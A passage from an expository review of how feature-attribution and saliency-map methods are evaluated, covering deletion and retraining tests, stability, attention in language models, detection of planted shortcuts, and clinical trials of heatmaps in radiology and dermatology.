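*RISE* (2018), by Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues, introduced two such tests, deletion and insertion. The deletion test removes pixels in order from highest score to lowest and reruns the network after each step. If the highest-scoring pixels are the ones that mattered, the label's probability should drop quickly, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. The insertion test starts with a blurred copy of the picture and restores the pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better. According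 to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, deletion sets pixels to zero, so the two tests also use different baselines.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.8 for "dog". The patch with the dog's face contributes 0.6 and the patch with its ears contributes 0.2. Two other patches, of grass and sky, contribute nothing. Each step of the deletion test removes a quarter of the picture, so

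area = (half the first value + the three middle values + half the last value) / 4

| Order of removal | Probability after removing 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Face, ears, grass, sky | 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.15 |
| Random order, on average | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0.40 |
| Sky, grass, ears, face | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 0.65 |

The test works here because the classifier still gives sensible outputs when patches are missing. Real classifiers are usually not trained on photographs with missing patches. Suppose this one output 0 whenever two or more patches were missing. The three areas would become 0.15, 0.25 and 0.30. The worst possible order would then score better than the random order did before, even though the classifier's outputs for whole photographs would be unchanged.

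Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. Their network correctly labelled 76.7% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to label the photographs was still there, so the first network failed mainly because the damaged photographs were unfamiliar.

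Deletion scores also vary with details that have nothing to do with the map. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, lists several such details: the size of the removed patches, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the probability of the predicted label or the true one. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the score depends on how strongly the detector responded to the pedestrian before anything was removed. Even when the strength of response was matched, the same detector and attribution method got different scores on two collections of driving scenes. A deletion score from one collection is therefore a poor guide to the method's score on another.

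### Retraining after the deletion

Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem with remove-and-retrain, which trains networks on damaged pictures so that they are familiar with such pictures when tested. For each attribution method, they removed the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test picture and trained five new networks from scratch on what was left. If the method had found the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly.

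They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, of which four were informative, and deliberately ranked those four last. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed features in ranked order without retraining the model, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

On three large collections of photographs, the popular methods Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than an edge filter or choosing pixels at random, and often did worse than random. SmoothGrad didn't help. Two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than chance. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad measures how much they vary between noisy copies of the image.

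But the map describes the original network, not the retrained one. Suppose a classifier recognises horses only by the source tag, and a faithful map ranks the tag first. If researchers cut the tag out of every picture and retrain, the new network can learn to recognise the horse itself. Its accuracy then barely drops, so the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy. They measure at several levels of removal because accuracy should fall sharply once all copies of the information are gone. In the horse example, that fall would come only after the horse had been removed too, so it wouldn't show that the map was right about the tag.

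Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove the general point with two-pixel images whose label always copies the first pixel. If a model uses the second pixel, a map that correctly marks that pixel gets a bad score, because the first pixel still reveals the label. A map that always marks the first pixel gets a perfect score, even though it contains no information about the model.

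They also found that blurry maps score better on the test. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, but it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, seemingly because neighbouring pixels can stand in for scattered missing ones but not for a large missing block. Song and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels from photographs of birds without using an attribution method. Retrained networks were still right 62% of the time when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 5% of the time when they formed one random rectangle. This bias may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

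The shape of the hole can also reveal the label. If a map outlines a bird closely, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that the holes alone carried almost as much information about the label as the damaged pictures did. The paper's alternative, ROAD, fills holes with noisy blends of the surrounding pixels, but Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD scores too, in 78 of 81 comparisons. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) proposes training a single network on pictures with holes whose positions are unrelated to the label or to any map. Damaged pictures are then no longer unfamiliar to the network, and it can't learn the label from the shape of the holes, but the method can test only networks trained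 in this way.

### Adversarial Information Masking

A more recent proposal leaves the network alone and changes what goes into the holes. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, first make an adversarial copy of the input, in which every feature may change slightly in a direction that makes the network more likely to be wrong. They make the changes just strong enough that the complete copy reduces the network's accuracy to about chance. They then copy selected features from it into the original, once starting with the highest-scoring features and once with the lowest-scoring ones. The difference between the two results is the map's score:

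separation = average over steps of (accuracy with the lowest-scoring features replaced − accuracy with the highest-scoring features replaced) / (accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the complete copies)

The steps go up to half of the features. A random map should score 0, because its highest-scoring features are no more important than its lowest-scoring ones. Hsieh and colleagues used random maps to check the test on pictures, sound recordings and EEG recordings of brain activity. With adversarial replacement, random maps averaged no more than 0.003 for any type of feature. Replacing features with zeros gave averages as high as 0.126 for time windows in EEG recordings, and a version of ROAD gave averages as high as 0.088 for sound spectrograms.

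For pictures, zeros also gave random maps a score of almost exactly 0, so passing this check isn't enough. Replacing up to half of the pixels, chosen at random, with zeros removed on average 76% of the accuracy the networks had to lose, compared with 53% for adversarial replacement.

The choice of replacement also changed which attribution method ranked first. For spectrograms, plain gradients had the best separation with ROAD-style filling, at 0.657, but scored 0.003 with adversarial replacement, about the same as random maps. In all six kinds of data compared, Hsieh and colleagues' test ranked a different method first than the other two tests did.

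They argue that theirs is more reliable, partly because a reliable test should rank the attribution methods in a similar order whether it removes the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring features first. The two rankings agreed best under adversarial replacement in 30 of 48 combinations of data and network, but on ImageNet they agreed more closely under ROAD-style filling for all three networks. Hsieh and colleagues also warn that consistent rankings can share the same bias.

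There is a further reason for caution. For a very small change,

effect of replacing a feature ≈ size of its change × size of its gradient

so the test should tend to favour maps that show the size of the gradient. On sound and EEG data, four of the five winning methods were variants of gradient maps that ignore the sign. On pictures, a relative of Grad-CAM won by a tiny margin, so the bias can't be the whole story. But a test made of small, deliberately misleading changes mostly shows where a network is easiest to mislead. A hospital that wants to know what its classifier would do without the chest tube is asking about a large change. Hsieh and colleagues suggest testing their method on artificial data in which the relevant features are known, which would help to settle how much this matters.

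### Agreement with radiologists

Maps can also be compared with an expert's outlines, which avoids deleting anything. A 2022 study by Saporta and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on ten chest X-ray findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide a reference, and three others did the same to measure how well people agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method. On average, its overlap with the reference outlines was still 24% lower than the second group's, and its brightest point landed inside the outline 29% less often than the point those radiologists chose. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, but its overlap was better than the radiologists' for collapsed or solidified areas of lung. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) cites the study as evidence of the maps' weaknesses.

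The classifier detected medical devices such as tubes very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's brightest point fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Grad-CAM may have been too coarse to mark a thin tube, or the map may have been right and the classifier recognised such patients by something else in the X-ray. Saporta and colleagues say it is hard to know whether the classifier or the attribution method caused the poor agreement, and more outlines from radiologists wouldn't help.

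Comparing a saliency map with experts' outlines tests the model and the map together. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of a network that detects fractures from the letters R and L. A faithful map of that network would highlight the letters and so fail to match any radiologist's outline. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) therefore treats outlines as a substitute for the correct map, which is unavailable, and also reports deletion and insertion scores. Agreement with experts measures plausibility, which is the right test for someone who wants software to point at the disease but not for someone who wants to know whether the classifier used that part of the image.

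Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) show in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* how misleading a plausible map can be. They compared 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps from three classifiers with boxes that radiologists drew around 14 kinds of finding. Even when a classifier was right, on average no more than about 15% of the map's importance fell inside the boxes. When classifiers named the wrong disease, their maps still highlighted abnormal areas more than expected by chance. In 51% of the cases where one classifier missed a finding, its map highlighted the finding's location. A hospital that checked only whether the highlighted areas looked sensible could therefore have approved many wrong answers. One classifier also narrowly failed a weight-randomisation check, so some of its maps may have reflected the X-ray more than what the classifier had learned.

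Benchmarks can also make agreement look better than it is. In the ImageNet pictures used for *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), objects fill so much of the frame that a random point falls inside the object's box about 61% of the time. A method that hits the box in two-thirds of photographs therefore does only slightly better than chance. The paper treats the share of a map's importance that falls within the object's exact outline as a better measure.

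### Stability

Perhaps a good map should stay much the same when the picture barely changes, unless that small change alters the prediction, in which case the map ought to change too. If added noise changes a network's prediction from "husky" to "wolf", the new map explains a different prediction. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar therefore compared maps only when the network's top label was unchanged. They tested four attribution methods on about 70,000 pictures, which they rotated by 15 degrees, shifted by 20 pixels, brightened, covered with noise or compressed.

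The filter removed a great deal. In two of the three collections, fewer than 1% of pictures kept their label after shifting, brightening or compression. Those figures are unusually low because the researchers hadn't trained the networks on these collections, but they show how easily an unfiltered test could end up measuring the network's instability. For ImageNet, whose pictures the networks had been trained to recognise, the results were:

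| Method | Similar layout | Similar ranking (0.5 = no relation) | Shared top 100 values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

Grad-CAM came first on all three collections. Small disturbances average out within the cells of its coarse grid, often 7 by 7 here, which makes the maps steadier but not more accurate. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar say clearly that stability is not the same as faithfulness. A program that drew the same heatmap for every picture would get a perfect score for stability.

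A faithful map can also score poorly. If a photograph of a dog is rotated by 15 degrees, the bright area over the dog's face should rotate with it. The test compares the two maps pixel by pixel without rotating the second one back, so a map scores lower for rotating with the image. This probably explains part of the finding that maps were less stable under rotation than under noise.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, think keeping the same label is too loose a condition. They want to compare only pictures for which the network also gives the label a similar raw score, and they train a generator to produce such pictures. But even equal scores can come from different evidence. If noise hides a dog's face and the network relies on the legs instead, a faithful map should shift to them.

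Stability and faithfulness do not always go together in practice either. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, compared 11 attribution methods on six measures. For one network, Grad-CAM tied for average rank with a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, although small disturbances changed Grad-CAM's maps nearly three times as much. The rankings also varied with the type of image. With another network, Grad-CAM's average rank was 2.67 on ImageNet and 7.78 on CT scans. People can also deliberately alter a map without changing the model's prediction, so stability under ordinary noise does not protect against manipulation.

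### Attention weights and language models

Researchers who work on text have also argued about what to measure. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention weights, which control how much a model mixes in from each word, don't explain its answers. The weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of removing each word. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different weights that gave almost the same output.

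Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year that one output can have more than one valid explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one input at a time and left the rest of the network as it was, although a network learns both together. When they trained whole networks to use different weights, they only partly succeeded, and a simpler network did better with the original weights than with the substitutes. On some tasks, though, equal weights for every word worked about as well, which suggests that attention had little to explain there. Poor agreement with gradients is a problem for attention only if gradients are the better guide, and neither side had known correct explanations to check this against.

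Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, ask a more limited question of both methods: do the words they pick matter more than words picked at random? They keep the highest-scoring 20% of the words, remove the rest and measure how much of the model's original score survives:

retention = (score with the kept words − score with no words) / (score with all the words − score with no words)

In their example, a model gives the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive. It gives 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 with no words. Retention is therefore 0.22 / 0.28, or 79%. They repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of words. If the chosen words do better than 46 of the 50, their win rate is 92%. Keeping a random set of words garbles the text just as much, so this comparison removes much of the distortion that garbled text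 causes in an ordinary deletion test.

Basu and Chakraborty removed words either by deleting them or by replacing them with words from other texts. They tested seven language models, small by current standards at 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on film reviews, news articles and pairs of sentences where the model judges whether one follows from the other. The largest difference was for Llama 3.2 on the sentence pairs. The words with the most attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, while the rates for gradients were 83.7% and 83.4%. Attention therefore did slightly better than gradients when words were deleted, but worse than chance when they were replaced.

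That case was extreme. Across 21 comparisons on shorter texts, the median difference between the two ways of removing words was 1.7 percentage points. For Qwen 2.5 on the same sentence pairs, attention's win rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher rate, probably because deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves little that resembles a review.

With deletion, the chosen words did worse than random ones in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method, and 14 of those involved gradients. In several film reviews, gradients ranked a word such as "a" highest and ignored the adjectives, and the win rate was zero. Basu and Chakraborty call such explanations anti-faithful. Some of the 18 win rates were as close to chance as 49.6%, and only two were below 40%, so the count somewhat overstates the problem. Still, a reader would expect every attribution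 method to do clearly better than random words, and many of these results did not.

With GPT-2 on the sentence pairs, the win rate for gradients also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 14.7% with one prompt to 68.6% with another. GPT-2 was right only about a third of the time on this three-way choice, so it was more or less guessing, and its explanations may have been unusually erratic.

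Basu and Chakraborty also compared win rates with the words that people had marked as important in the sentence pairs. For the three models they checked, the correlation was never larger than 0.033, so explanations that matched people's choices were no more likely to be faithful. Finding out whether a faithfulness score predicts how well people understand a model would take separate experiments with people. Basu and Chakraborty recommend that developers test an attribution method on the model, task and language they intend to use, and remove words in both ways. If the results agree, the evidence is fairly strong. If they differ by 44 points, the difference shows how uncertain the measurement is, and the developer should not report either number alone.

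## Whether maps find shortcuts nobody suspected

A developer who suspects that a pneumonia detector relies on a hospital's tag can choose X-rays that show the tag, draw saliency maps for "pneumonia" and check whether the tag is highlighted. Discovering an unknown shortcut is harder, because the developer doesn't know which X-rays to choose or where to look, and the cue may be missing from every X-ray they open.

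Nobody had suspected the source tag on the horse photographs until maps revealed it. But such successes can't show how often maps miss a shortcut, because a missed shortcut usually stays unknown. To measure the miss rate, researchers plant a cue themselves and check whether the maps reveal it.

### Planted cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate age groups from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis in knees and name breeds of dog. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training pictures of a single class. To find out whether a network had learned the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and calculated

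reliance = share of these pictures that the network now assigns to the cue's class

They treated networks above 0.85 as relying on the cue, and networks below 0.1 for every cue and class as clean.

To simulate a tester who knows about the tag, the researchers made saliency maps for pictures that contained it. They then measured how similar each map was to an ideal map that marks only the tag. Identical maps would score 1, and they regard 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity.

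| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, clean network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when a network relied on it, but they marked it almost as strongly for many clean networks. For dogs, the gradient maps of the clean networks were even closer to the ideal than those of the networks that relied on the tag. Some of this brightness may be faithful, because a clean network could respond slightly to the tag without changing its answer, and the reliance score counts only changed answers. Even so, a developer who took a bright tag as proof of reliance would reject sound models, as the watermark experiment also showed. Pasting the tag into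 other pictures, as the researchers did to calculate reliance, is a much better way to confirm a suspicion. For the blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even when the tester knew what to look for.

To imitate a tester who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues drew maps only of pictures without it, then compared the maps from networks that relied on the tag with those from clean networks. They concluded that the maps would not alert anyone, but their figures support this less directly than they suggest. On the hand X-rays, three of the four methods had similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps did differ. However, two networks' maps can differ for many reasons, and a developer usually has only one network.

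The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people not warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The median for a clean classifier was 4 with or without the maps. The maps therefore made people more hesitant about the faulty classifier, but their typical answer was neutral. A warning about shortcuts changed neither median for people who saw the maps.

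Only the group that had received the warning and used concept activation had a median below 3 for the faulty classifier. Concept activation measures how strongly a chosen concept, such as stripes, affects a label. Someone has to choose the concept first, so the method can't discover a cue nobody has thought of.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Stephen Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers in an image classifier, each of which made it give a particular wrong answer. They then tried 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained the triggers. This was an easier test than a real audit, where nobody would know which pictures contained a trigger, but the methods still often failed to pick the trigger out. Occlusion, one of the oldest and simplest methods, did best. This makes sense because occlusion measures how covering part of a picture changes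 the answer, and covering a trigger undoes its effect.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, defended the maps against the negative results of the tag experiment by arguing that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In their example with simple drawn shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for marking a planted stripe, while a perfect map scored 1.

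Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human tester with a second classifier, which took one explanation and predicted whether the network behind it relied on a planted cue. For each cue they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without, and kept 30 of each kind for the final test. With Integrated Gradients maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one collection of shapes and at least 98% of the time on another, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second collection it did as well even when the maps were for pictures that had no cue and belonged to an unrelated class. The researchers saw nothing in those maps that a person could have used.

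Maps can therefore contain information about a shortcut that people don't notice. However, the second classifier had learned from the maps of 70 networks with the same planted cue, and a developer who could supply such examples would already know the shortcut.

### Cues with no place to highlight

Maps are less likely to expose a shortcut that people can't see than one with a clear location, such as a blurred background. In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's race from several kinds of medical image, although experts can't see what gives it away, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025). If a disease is more common among patients of one race in the training data, a diagnostic network could use race as a shortcut. Its map might be bright over the lungs,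 but a radiologist couldn't tell from it that the network had responded to race there. The hospital that took an X-ray is a similar cue, since Zech and colleagues found that most regions of the image were each enough to identify it.

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling (2024) trained networks on a deliberately absurd task, predicting from knee X-rays which patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUROC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. A knee doesn't show what a person eats or drinks, so the networks presumably used other information in the images about the patients or how the X-rays were taken. A heatmap that was bright over the joint could have been mistaken for evidence of a real link between knees and diet. People recognise the shortcut here because the label is absurd, but the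 same kind of result might have seemed plausible if the label had been the risk of a future fracture.

### Pooling many maps

A pattern that is invisible in one heatmap may become clear across hundreds. SpRAy groups similar heatmaps without needing a list of suspected shortcuts, and a person then looks at the groups and decides which reflect a bad strategy.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested how well SpRAy's groups show which pictures have the shortcut when data are scarce. The study used nine versions of five image collections. In eight of the nine versions, only 10 of the 1,000 pictures belonged to each rare group. One such group was unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, where nearly all bold watermarks were on smiling faces.

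The groups were usable in five of the nine versions, and consistently accurate only for simple drawings of a red square, where the shortcut was the brightness of the background. In one version of the faces, SpRAy put 30 pictures in the group for unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, and only 20% of them belonged there. This was a severe test compared with the horse photographs, where about a fifth had the source tag and SpRAy had far more examples to group.

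The researchers also knew which cue they were looking for. Automatic grouping almost never gave usable results, so they plotted the maps and drew boundaries around the clusters by hand. They tried many settings, including which layer of the network to take the maps from, and checked whether the clusters matched the cue. They doubt that someone who didn't know about the cue could have reproduced their results.

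When SpRAy missed the intended shortcut, it may sometimes have found another one. In slides of breast cancer tissue, it grouped pictures by a black bar that covered part of a few images and happened to appear only in healthy tissue, instead of by the colour difference between two hospitals. In a collection where the intended shortcut for blond hair was gender, it often grouped pictures by background colour. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features and did not test whether the networks relied on them. A simple test would have been to add the bar to pictures of cancer and check whether the network's predictions changed.

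OSCAR, the method that Achara and colleagues introduced in December 2025, starts from a named suspicion. Suppose auditors want to know whether a network that recognises blond hair uses gender. They need the network itself, a second network that predicts gender, and a reference network that predicts hair colour after training on data in which gender and hair colour are roughly unrelated. OSCAR divides every picture into the same regions, ranks the regions by their average attribution and takes each region's median rank across the test pictures. It then calculates

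e₁ = audited network's ranks − ranks predicted from the reference network

e₂ = gender network's ranks − ranks predicted from the reference network

shortcut score = correlation between e₁ and e₂

A high score means that the audited network and the gender network emphasise the same regions more than expected from the reference network.

In the most unbalanced training set, all but 25 of the 5,000 blond people were women and all but 25 of the 5,000 others were men. Networks trained on it scored between 0.85 and 0.97. Scores fell as the researchers added more blond men and more women with other hair colours, and eventually became negative. Chest X-ray networks trained on data that linked fluid around the lungs to the patient's sex scored between 0.76 and 0.92, and their scores also fell as the data became more balanced.

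The researchers then used the maps to weaken the influence of the suspicious regions inside the networks. Accuracy for whichever combination of gender and hair colour a network handled worst rose from 21% to 75% for one network and from 17% to 38% for another. When they shuffled the regions first, it averaged only 21% and 27%, so the locations mattered. On the chest X-rays, the same treatment raised worst-group accuracy by about 4 points for one network and lowered it by about 1 point for another. Achara and colleagues think the cues for sex are spread across an X-ray, while the fluid varies in position, which would make it harder to weaken one without the other.

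OSCAR requires labels for the suspected attribute, enough balanced data for the reference network, and pictures that line up with one another. Auditors who have those labels and a balanced test set can already compare the network's accuracy between groups without drawing a map. OSCAR adds an estimate of where the shortcut is. A follow-up paper, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), makes OSCAR's comparison separately for each picture and groups the results, since one collection may contain several patterns. Auditors still need to know the attribute in advance.

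### Hiding the region that should matter

Auditors can test for a shortcut without first identifying it if they know which part of the image the model ought to use. They hide that part and see whether the model still works. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. Networks trained on complete X-rays detected fluid around the lungs with an AUROC of 0.86 when the lungs were hidden, and 0.47 when only the lungs were visible.

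The second figure is less damning than it looks, because a mask that closely follows the outline of the lungs may cut away the fluid that collects around them. When the visible area was a rectangle that included the lungs and their surroundings, the AUROC rose to 0.91. The outline of a mask can also reveal information about what it hides.

Hiding the whole rectangle removes both the lungs' surroundings and their outline. Networks trained and tested on what was left still detected pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.74. The rest of the image therefore contained information about the label, though a network trained on complete X-rays might not use it. A radiology resident who looked at X-rays with the lungs or the rectangle hidden found only 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. Networks trained on X-rays with either region hidden had AUROCs between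 0.51 and 0.63 on X-rays from another collection, so most of what they had learned did not apply to the new images.

Sourget and colleagues also drew SHAP maps, which highlighted a pacemaker in some patients with an enlarged heart. A doctor could easily recognise this as a possible shortcut. When the researchers hid the lungs and heart, the maps highlighted areas near the edge of the image for no apparent reason. The masking test shows that a network can work without the relevant anatomy, but maps like these may not reveal what it uses instead.

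Masking parts of an image doesn't reveal shortcuts inside the relevant region. Doctors look for glaucoma, an eye disease, at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested on photographs with the disc hidden had an AUROC of 0.58, while those that saw only the disc had 0.78, as one would hope. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma pictures alone, the AUROC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. They had apparently learned to use the size of the disc, which isn't a sign of glaucoma by itself. A saliency map that highlighted the disc would have looked right despite this shortcut.

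### Correcting a model through its maps

If a map shows a model relying on the wrong region, a developer might try to train the model until the map looks right. This kind of training minimises

prediction error + λ × mismatch between the map and the object's outline

where λ sets how much the map matters. The hope is that a network whose map stays on the object will also base its answers on the object.

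Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this with pictures of clothes pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. They compared training on the maps with adding pictures of the clothes without any background to the training set.

Training on the maps increased the share of attribution on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on pictures where the shortcut no longer predicted the label improved by at most 1.6 points on average, compared with up to 4.8 for changing the training pictures. Changing the pictures worked best against the square and strongly predictive backgrounds. It helped less against the tint, because cutting out the clothes doesn't remove the tint from them.

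The researchers chose λ by checking which value worked best on pictures without a predictive shortcut. A developer who has no such pictures might gain less. The test also used small artificial images, so the gains could differ on X-rays.

In one case, Dembinsky and colleagues combined both kinds of training. The network became more accurate without the shortcut and relied more on the clothes, and its maps highlighted the clothes more. But the maps also became less faithful in a test that altered the highlighted pixels, apparently because they had changed more than the network's behaviour had. A developer who has trained a network to produce good-looking maps therefore can't treat those maps as independent evidence that the shortcut is gone.

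Explanations can also help a developer decide how to change the training data. Delzer and Bender tested a method that makes counterfactual images and asks a teacher whether the correct label has really changed. It then adds the misleading images to the training data with their original label. If making a watermark bolder changes the network's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the network is trained on that picture with the label "not smiling". The method had the best average accuracy across groups in six of the nine versions, and in one version of the smiling task it raised that accuracy from 51% to 80%. It made no difference in one of the cancer versions. The teacher was another network, trained on balanced data. A human expert would have had to judge about 4,000 altered pictures for a collection of 1,000.

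## Whether seeing a map improves people's judgement

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) points out that hospitals that show a heatmap beside each prediction assume doctors will notice when the bright area is in the wrong place. Researchers have tested how much maps help by comparing people's decisions with and without them. Some studies measure trust, usually by asking people how much they trust the AI or how confident they feel. Others measure how accurate people are with the AI's help. Only a few measure whether people can tell when the AI is wrong, although hospitals rely on doctors to do this.

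Maps can make people more accurate overall but worse at catching the AI's errors. Suppose an AI correctly answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Without maps, doctors accept 80% of its right answers and overrule 60% of its wrong ones, so they get 72 + 6 = 78 cases right. If maps lead them to accept 90% of the right answers but overrule only 40% of the wrong ones, they get 81 + 4 = 85 right. Something similar happened to the radiologists in the trial by Senoner and colleagues.

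Accepting an AI's wrong answers is called over-reliance, and it happens without maps too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing an AI's suggestion. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

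### A trial with deliberately biased models

In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

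Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one such model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

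Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% (95% interval 68.3 to 77.8). The table shows how it changed, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps could have helped, made no difference or done harm. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would leave clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI. With the standard model, the confidence intervals with and without heatmaps overlap so much that the extra 1.5 points could easily be chance.

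A biased model also did more harm than a standard one did good. On the trial's central estimates, predictions alone would make clinicians more accurate overall only if fewer than about one in five came from a biased model:

2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 20%

The same calculation for predictions with heatmaps gives 33%. These break-even points are rough because the intervals are wide, but they show why a small average benefit from AI is weak evidence that it would help at a hospital where the model often relies on a shortcut.

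The heatmaps seem to have been accurate for the biased models. Bone density falls with age, so a bright area over the bones was a clue that the model was using the patient's age. To benefit from it, a clinician had to notice the bones, remember that they reveal age, and conclude that the model was predicting pneumonia from age instead of from the lungs. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The trial's participants were not radiologists and saw only a few maps from each kind of model, so we can't tell from the trial whether an auditor who compared hundreds of maps would spot the fault.

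### Explanations that name what the AI found

Dermatologists have tested explanations that name the features a system found in an image and outline each one, so they don't have to guess what a bright area means. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which distinguishes melanoma from ordinary moles. It detects features that dermatologists already use, such as thick branched lines or black dots near the edge, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two signs of it.

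The study measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on melanomas and on moles. It was 66.2% when clinicians worked alone, 72.3% when they saw the system's diagnosis and 73.2% when they also saw its explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant among the 116 participants. But the explanations increased clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system's diagnoses by 18%. Clinicians also agreed with 67.9% of the system's wrong diagnoses, up from 63.0%, although this increase could be due to chance. Greater trust is not a benefit in itself if accuracy doesn't improve.

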